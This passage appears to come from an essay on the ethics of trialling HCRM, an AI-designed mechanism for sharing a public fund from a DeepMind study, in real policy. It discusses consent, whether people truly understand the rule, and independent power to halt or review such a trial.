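In the HCRM study, participants gave informed consent, and an ethics committee approved the work. DeepMind ran the committee, but outside academics chaired and staffed it. This is reasonable oversight for a half-hour game, but people can't opt out of a tax or a pension rule so easily, and a majority's consent to a trial isn't consent from everyone else. A field trial could begin with volunteers and guarantee that nobody ends up with less than under the old rule. But volunteers may like the new rule more than others would, and with that guarantee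 the trial couldn't show how people would react to a loss.

Meaningful consent also requires an explanation that people understand. Asking them whether a rule is clear is a poor test of whether they understand it. Koster and colleagues report that players rated HCRM as more transparent and predictable than an equal split of the fund, a result they call perhaps incongruous. The players may have been expressing general approval. A better test would show people some contributions and ask them to predict the payouts. Designers could also run the election with a written explanation for half the groups, because a rule that wins only when voters haven't read an explanation of it is a poor candidate for public use.

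A trial also needs someone with the power to end it, and that person should not be the designer or anyone who profits from its success. A minority of the people affected should be able to demand a review, because the majority may be content while a few lose heavily. The old rule should stay ready for use, because whoever is in charge will hesitate to stop the trial if stopping it would leave people with no payments at all.
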